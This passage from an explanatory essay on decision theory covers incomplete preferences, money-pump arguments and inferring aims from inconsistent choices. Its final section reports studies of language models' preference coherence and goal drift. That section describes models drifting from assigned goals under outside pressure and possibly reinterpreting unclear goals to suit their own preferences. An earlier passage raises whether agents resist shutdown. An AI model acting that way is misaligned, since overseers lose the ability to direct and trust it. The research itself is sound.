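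As with the pizza toppings, an extra dollar doesn't settle her choice, so she isn't simply indifferent. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) analyse tests like this, which change one option slightly. They conclude that the tests need not reveal a problem for rational choice, and arguably reveal one only if the preferences are complete.

Unlike the academic's preferences, the woman's don't force her to accept either trade. Thornley suggests that she follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she may keep the album, but she won't swap it for the egg alone.

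To follow the policy, she has to remember what she gave up. But she never has to act against a strict preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can reason backwards. Suppose the policy did force her to take Y when she preferred X. It could only rule out X because she had turned down something better, W. Since Y is worse than X and X is worse than W, Y is also worse than W. If she had seen this coming, she would have kept W. If she hadn't, the policy might go against her preferences, but then we can blame her loss on what she didn't know.

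Gustafsson would reject the policy because it makes her choice depend on the past. He assumes, and defends later in his book, that what it is rational to choose depends only on what the agent can still reach. Suppose a second woman has owned her album for years and gets the same offer of the egg. Thornley's policy allows only the second woman to accept, whereas Gustafsson's principle implies that if she may accept, the first woman may too.

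To show that incomplete preferences force a loss rather than merely permit one, he also needs a principle of precaution. Roughly, an agent should avoid a situation where it might rationally make itself worse off and can't make itself better off. Critics find this unconvincing because the woman can enter such a situation and not make the harmful choice.

Gustafsson's principle is plausible when the past is irrelevant to what an agent cares about. But here the woman uses her history only to choose between things she hasn't ranked. This is much easier for her than resolute choice is for Ruth, who has to work when she would rather go to dinner. Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, the coherence argument works only if capable agents won't follow such a policy, and it is hard to see why they wouldn't.

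### Petersen's choice rule

Thornley's policy stops the woman from accepting a loss, but an agent can also miss a gain. If she starts with the egg alone, the trader might offer her the album for it, and then the egg with a dollar for the album. If she trades only for things she strictly prefers, she will refuse the album and miss the dollar. A fuller version of Thornley's policy rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence would end in something she prefers. Under this version, she must either accept both trades or stop at the album.

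Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves more general results about such agents. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit this. An agent that is both is invulnerable. The woman tossing coins is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

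The choice rule develops one from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015). Under Bradley's rule, an agent eliminates every option it likes less than another, and then any option it finds exactly as good as one it has eliminated. Petersen applies this to whole plans and adds a tie-breaker. Among the plans acceptable now, the agent avoids any that was, at an earlier point, worse than another acceptable plan. The woman can keep the egg and the dollar, or swap them for the album and stop. She can't plan to swap twice, and after the first swap the tie-breaker still excludes the second swap.

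Petersen requires that the agent's preferences contain no loop with a strict preference in it, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. Subject to that, the results depend on how the agent looks ahead:

- An agent that looks only at the current choice is unexploitable if there is no uncertainty, even with Bradley's rule.
- A naive chooser is invulnerable under Petersen's rule. If there is uncertainty, the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
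- A sophisticated chooser, who reasons backwards, is invulnerable under Petersen's rule even without that condition on probabilities. Bradley's rule is not enough here.

Petersen's framework also requires preferences to stay stable as the agent moves through its choices. The hyperbolic discounter does not meet this condition, so these results do not show that she can avoid losing to the trader.

An agent following such a rule still has incomplete preferences, as we can show by adding a fourth option, B+, which is the album with a dollar. From A, A+ and B, the agent will take A+ or B but never A. A complete ranking can match this by treating A+ and B as equally good. But then B+ is better than A+, so an agent with that ranking would always take B+ from A+, B and B+, while the agent with the gap might take either A+ or B+.

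An agent might still lose the gaps in its preferences over a long series of choices, as past choices rule out more and more options. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices it may face. If unexpected choices arise, trammelling can occur, but it has a limit. Suppose a man ranks all concerts against one another and all restaurants against one another, but never a concert against a restaurant. If no chance events are involved, he is still left with at least two options between which his choice is arbitrary, the best concert and the best restaurant. In general, there are at least as many such options as there are classes of comparable things.

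Petersen illustrates the case of known choices with a mule that can't compare hay with water. When it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it picked the hay arbitrarily. Wentworth objects that the rule just moves the trammelling to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favoured the plan. Petersen replies that an agent that takes B from a choice of A, A+ and B might take A+ if it faced the same choice again, so picking B doesn't show that it prefers B. Both points apply to the mule. Once it is walking, we can predict where it will go from its plan alone, but we need its preferences to predict what it would do if it chose again.

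### Contracts between the parts

*Why Not Subagents?* illustrates incomplete preferences with a pizza committee made up of John and David, who each have a veto. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Each could therefore agree to waive one veto if the other waives his.

Suppose half the time they have a mushroom pizza and get a single offer to trade it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and get a single offer to trade it for pepperoni. Before they know which it will be, they can sign a contract to accept whichever trade is offered.

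| | Possible results | David's average utility | John's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the contract | Half mushroom, half anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| With the contract | Half anchovy, half pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |

They have anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom, so both gain. The contract also ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which makes their preferences complete.

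If the second situation came up three times as often as the first, the same contract would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, because he would give up anchovy too often. To avoid this, they can agree that David waives his veto with a probability of only one third, decided by a random draw when they sign. They then get anchovy as often as they would without a contract, and both men's averages rise by 0.25.

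The essay generalises from this to any case where an agent prefers option A to option B and has no preference between a third option, C, and either of them. A suitable contract can then move some probability from B to A. If no three options are related in this way, the preferences already fit a utility function. Preferences with such gaps would therefore be unstable in any agent whose parts can make contracts.

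The essay presents this as an intuitive sketch, not a rigorous proof, and acknowledges several weaknesses. John and David need to agree on how likely each offer is. They also look ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. If Ruth's motives are to make such a deal, something has to hold them to it, which was also the difficulty with Ngo's bargaining goals.

### Whether the agent wants the contract

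Thornley replies that the contract helps only because the committee follows a short-sighted veto rule. Suppose an agent with the same preferences chooses a plan before it knows which pizza it will have. Accepting both trades has a higher average on both utility functions than refusing them, so the agent rejects the plan of refusing. If its plan later requires swapping mushroom for anchovy, it can do so because it has no preference between the two. It gets the full benefit of the contract without changing its preferences.

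Petersen also argues that an invulnerable agent has no reason to prefer a commitment to what it would have done anyway, because no other course of action would predictably leave it better off by its own preferences. John and David want their contract because each has his own utility function to protect, but a single agent with gaps in its preferences need not contain parts with their own utility functions.

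Wentworth answers that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered, and that this problem is easy to miss in examples with a few fully known choices. Thornley responds by treating an uncertain future as a gamble. If the woman gives up the egg for the album, there may be a small chance that the trader will later offer her the egg with a dollar. She can compare the egg with that gamble, and may reasonably have no preference between them.

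One critic thought that she must prefer the gamble, because it never leaves her with anything worse than the egg and sometimes leaves her with something better. Thornley shows that this rule leads in a circle. If we apply it to coin tosses, each of these must be better than the next:

1. the album;
2. a toss between the album less a dollar and the egg plus a dollar;
3. the egg;
4. a toss between the egg less a dollar and the album plus a dollar;
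5. the album.

At every step, if the coin lands one way she gets something strictly better than what the next item gives her, and if it lands the other way she gets something she can't compare with it, so the album would have to be better than itself.

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) continues the dispute about which gambles count as losses by contrasting two principles. Stochastic Dominance requires a person to prefer one gamble to another if the first gives her the same chances of outcomes she prefers. Statewise Maximality permits her not to rank one gamble below another if the first is guaranteed not to turn out worse.

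The principles can conflict. Suppose one gamble gives the woman the egg plus a dollar on heads and the album plus a dollar on tails, while another gives her the album on heads and the egg on tails. The first gives her the same chances of the egg and the album, with an extra dollar either way, so Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer it. But however the coin lands, she has no preference between the two results, so Statewise Maximality allows her not to prefer the first gamble. If only outcomes and their chances matter, she gives up a dollar by choosing the second, but if we compare the gambles' results for each way the coin could land, she can't identify any loss.

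### Whether it will make itself a utility maximiser

An agent that doesn't look ahead may well miss gains, but it won't notice them, so it has no motive to change its preferences. An agent that does look ahead can avoid the loss by planning. Thornley concludes that neither will complete its preferences in order to stop losing.

*Why Not Subagents?* also allows that a designer, evolution or a training process could look ahead and give a short-sighted agent complete preferences, without the agent ever choosing them. Whether completing its preferences would help depends on what the agent is likely to encounter. Suppose a short-sighted agent has to choose between the egg and the album in one of two equally likely worlds. In the first, taking the album would lead to an offer of the egg plus a dollar. In the second, taking the egg would lead to an offer of the album plus a dollar. If the agent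 takes the egg with probability *p*, its chance of missing the better version of what it took is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5. Making it always choose the egg, or always choose the album, would not change this.

Thornley's own proposal for keeping artificial agents willing to shut down relies on gaps in their preferences, and he also concedes that an agent has no obvious reason to protect a gap. If it came to prefer the egg to the album, it would choose the egg, and by its old preferences that would be no worse. So it might drift towards complete preferences for some other reason, even if losses don't push it towards them. Agents with complete preferences may also be simpler to build and just as capable, but that is a claim about engineering and doesn't depend on anyone losing money.

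The hyperbolic discounter has a better reason to change herself, because she does lose by her preferences. Five days ahead, she would want to make sure she still prefers the 100 on the day. But if she could first change herself only on the day, she would want to keep her preference for the 40. She might end up with a consistent utility function either way, but which one would depend on when she could make the change.

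A defender of the coherence argument can save its conclusion by letting utility depend on an agent's whole history, including its own actions. The egg would then count as a different outcome for someone who had given up the egg and a dollar. But such a function can describe almost any behaviour, so it tells us little about whether an agent will gather resources or resist being shut down. Critics were still making this point in 2026, arguing that an agent could care about how it acts as well as what it achieves, and that this would make it safer. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales also recommends using several models of advanced AI, and thinks that how such a system makes decisions sometimes matters less than what goals, if any, it is likely to develop.

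## Inferring an agent's aims from inconsistent conduct

We have known all along what Ruth wants, because we made her up. An observer has only what she says and does. Suppose a colleague hears her say on Monday that she will work on Friday evening, and on Friday he sees her in the restaurant. At least four explanations fit:

- Her preference changed. By Friday she no longer cared about winning grants.
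- She discounts the future hyperbolically, so her preference reversed as dinner came near. By Saturday she will wish she had worked.
- She made a mistake. On Friday she thought the deadline was a week later than it was.
- She never meant to work. She said so on Monday to please her head of department.

All four explanations predict that she goes out on Friday evening, so watching that evening more closely won't help the colleague much. He needs to see what she chooses in other situations. The table shows three that would help, and what each explanation predicts for them.

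| Situation | Changed preference | Discounting | Mistake | Never meant it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Monday, she makes a private and binding choice for Friday | Work | Work | Work | Dinner |
| On Friday, she chooses for a Friday next month, with another application due | Dinner | Work | Work | Dinner |
| On Friday, someone reminds her of the deadline before she leaves | Dinner | Dinner | Work | Dinner |

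No two columns are the same, so the three choices would identify the explanation, as long as only one is true. But Ruth could be a hyperbolic discounter who also has the date wrong. The choice on Monday has to be private because otherwise she might still be trying to please someone. Asking her on Saturday why she went would be easier, but people often construct their reasons after they act.

### Testing for a utility function

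Economists can test whether any utility function fits a person's choices without first assuming what she wants. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013), Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran such a test online with 1,182 Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided a budget of points between two accounts, *x* and *y*, and the relative price of points in the two accounts varied. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid out one of its two accounts, each with an even chance, at €0.25 a point.

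Suppose one budget allows up to 100 points in *x* or 50 in *y*, and a woman chooses 20 in *x* and 40 in *y*. Another budget allows up to 50 in *x* or 100 in *y*, and she chooses 40 in *x* and 20 in *y*. Her second choice would have used only 40/100 + 20/50 = 80 per cent of the first budget, so she seems to prefer her first choice. But her first choice would also have used only 80 per cent of the second budget, so she seems to prefer her second choice. If she always likes having more points, no utility function fits both choices.

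The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out contradictions like this one. If a person's choices imply, directly or through a chain of other choices, that A is at least as good as B, she must never choose B when A would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices obeys the axiom if and only if some utility function fits them all.

One inconsistent choice is enough to violate the axiom, so Choi and colleagues also used an index that Afriat proposed in 1972. The index is the largest fraction by which one can multiply every budget and remove all contradictions. The woman in the example scores 0.8 because the option she passed over would have used up 80 per cent of her budget, so at that level it no longer counts as cheaper.

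The Dutch participants averaged 0.881. In an earlier laboratory study, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, although they made 50 choices each and so had more chances to contradict themselves. Older participants in the Dutch study scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people with low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than people with high incomes. Among 517 households, Choi and colleagues found that those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had about 18 per cent more wealth, after adjusting for income, education and family circumstances. The estimate ranges from 15 to 19 per cent across their analyses, and they kept the estimate in the version published in 2014. The scores therefore seem to reflect something that matters outside the experiment, though a correlation can't show that inconsistent choices make people poorer.

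Someone can choose badly and still get a high score. A person who puts every point in *x* scores a perfect 1, even though she often buys the more expensive points when both accounts are equally likely to pay. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with their mirror images, in which the two accounts are swapped. The average score then fell to 0.733.

Choi and colleagues note that choices may also break the axiom when a person's utility depends on something that changes, such as time. The test would therefore detect Ruth's reversal only if it combined her choices from Monday and Friday.

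### A utility function that fits everything

One could remove the contradiction between the two days by giving an evening at work one value on Monday and another on Friday. Enough distinctions of this kind can remove any contradiction. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. This function fits any conduct if the description of each situation includes everything that has happened so far.

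We can measure what is lost by counting the records each theory allows. Suppose we note for four weeks whether Ruth plans on Monday to work or go out on Friday, and which she then does. The options are the same every week, and she never learns anything new. Each week has four possible combinations of plan and action, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible records. If she is never indifferent, a fixed utility function allows only two of them. Either she plans to work and works every week, or she plans to go out and goes out every week. Hyperbolic discounting with a fixed *k* adds one more, in which she plans to work every week but always goes out. A function with separate values for every date allows all 256, so it fits whatever she does in the first four weeks but gives us no basis for predicting the fifth.

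Letting utility depend on circumstances is still useful if we say beforehand which circumstances count. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the value of an evening at work depends on which other options are available. The model could turn out to be false, because it predicts that Ruth will never pay to make a tempting option available. If we instead explain her Fridays by adding a new circumstance whenever she surprises us, we are only recording what she did.

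### Working back from choices to utilities

In inverse planning, a researcher assumes a model of how people choose and uses it to infer what a particular person wants. The inference is Bayesian, like rationalisation in Cushman's account, but it covers the person's utilities, beliefs and way of planning all at once.

A common assumption is that people choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(α × expected utility). If α is 0, they choose at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably they choose the best option. When α is 1 and one of two options has an expected utility 1 unit higher than the other, they choose it 73 per cent of the time.

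This assumption treats every departure from the best choice as random noise, which can lead to wrong inferences when people make the same mistake repeatedly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program that allows only for noise will infer that she wants to smoke, so Evans and colleagues wrote one that also allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting.

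The test involves people looking for lunch in a small simulated town. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but passes a donut shop and eats there instead. Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut shop. If the program assumes that both know the town, it infers that Alice either chooses very erratically or is a naive discounter who didn't foresee the temptation. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop. Beth's detour suggests that she is a sophisticated discounter, who foresees the temptation and plans around it.

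If the program has no information about what Alice knows, more explanations are possible. The donut shop has another branch closer to where she started, and she may not have known it was open, or she may prefer the one she went to. Ruth's colleague faces similar possibilities. Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain Alice's route without telling them anything else about her. False beliefs and a preference for the branch she went to ranked above temptation, as they did in the program. But people who had seen her go to the cafe twice before, and knew that she was familiar with the town, thought temptation was the best explanation.

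Evans and colleagues then gave the program three trips by one person, who ate donuts on two of them and went to the cafe by Beth's detour on the other. The program put the probability that this person preferred the cafe at 0.59. A version without time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the cafe trip as noise. The two programs reached opposite conclusions from the same trips because they make different assumptions about how the person chooses. Evans and colleagues also report that 54 per cent of 50 people gave the same answer as their program, but this is weak support because guessing would produce about the same result.

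### Preferences and planners

Evans and colleagues specified which biases their program should look for. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer could learn both a person's biases and her preferences from her conduct alone. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into conduct. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. An observer sees only the conduct that the two produce together.

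Suppose Ruth always plans on Monday to work and always goes out on Friday. At least five pairs produce this conduct:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| The grant is worth more than dinner | Overvalues whatever is near |
| The same numbers with a minus sign | Does what the planner above would do if the minus sign were removed |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the highest immediate reward |
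| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the lowest immediate reward |
| 0 for everything | Does the same things whatever the reward |

Every reward function fits Ruth's conduct, because each can be paired with a planner that produces her actions whatever the reward. More observation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. The three situations in the earlier table could distinguish the four explanations only because we assumed that Ruth is trying to get what she wants, with some particular failing.

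Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that this doesn't help either. A program can work out Ruth's conduct from any pair that fits, and a few more lines will turn that conduct into any of the last three pairs in the table. So none of those three needs a much longer program than the simplest pair that fits. The second pair's program is about as short as the first pair's, because it only adds minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether Ruth wants the grant or wants to avoid getting it.

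Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones. A realistic planner has to specify every human bias in detail. For example, people will pay more for something after thinking of an unrelated high number, and the planner would have to include why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language that expresses the sensible pair as a single symbol.

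Someone who only wants to predict what Ruth will do doesn't need to know which of the five pairs is correct, because all five give the same predictions. But the choice matters to someone who wants to help her, since an assistant that adopted the second pair would try to keep her from finishing the application. It also matters for whether she should have kept her resolution. Thoma suggested judging Ruth by what she cares about rather than by what she prefers on Friday, but we can't tell what she cares about from her conduct alone.

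Yet people judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few of these "normative assumptions", together with enough data, would settle the rest. One such assumption might be that people usually mean what they say when they are calm and have no reason to lie, which would favour the first pair for Ruth. But her speech is part of her conduct, so nothing she says could establish the assumption. People also don't share all such assumptions. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

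Another reply is that biases may be sensible ways of saving effort in the environment where people evolved, so an observer could infer the planner by asking what would have served people best there. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is very hard in practice and wrongly assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for. They are more hopeful about a method that first treats people as rational apart from noise, then adjusts the planner to fit their systematic mistakes. That starting point is also a normative assumption, although few people would dispute it.

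### Language models

Researchers now test whether a utility function fits the choices of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models, including GPT-4o, to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. A single utility function with some random variation fitted the choices of larger models better, and in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. When the largest models answered open questions, they named the outcome with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later fitted a hyperbola, but nobody tested whether its choices would change as the later date approached. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, choose a task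 and then start on it. More capable models again had fewer cycles, though the order of the options strongly affected several models' choices.

A language model's ranking of outcomes may have little influence on what it does elsewhere. In June, Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices. The models then wrote essays and other texts, on the understanding that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their text was the best. Judges preferred the text written for an outcome the model ranked highly only 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The models wrote worse when the outcome was harmful and better when urged to try hard, so they were not simply ignoring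 the sponsor. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026) reports that models choose coherently between economic options but are swayed by irrelevant features such as an option's position. In August, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models estimate what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. Those answers were judgements about someone else's preferences, not the models' own.

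Other experiments test whether a model keeps to a goal during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (*Technical Report*, 2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini a goal in a simulated stock market, such as making a profit, while emails and news pressed them to cut emissions instead. All four drifted from their goal to some degree, though much less when the instructions told them to ignore everything else. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 rounds in GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3-235B. But when the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3-235B took over from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted, it drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 held to its goal consistently across the experiments. It is hard to tell whether a model that drifts has changed its aim. GPT-5-mini stopped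 drifting after a takeover once its instructions said it had to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held. It may have misunderstood the original instructions, but Menon and colleagues think a model might also interpret an unclear goal to suit preferences it already has.
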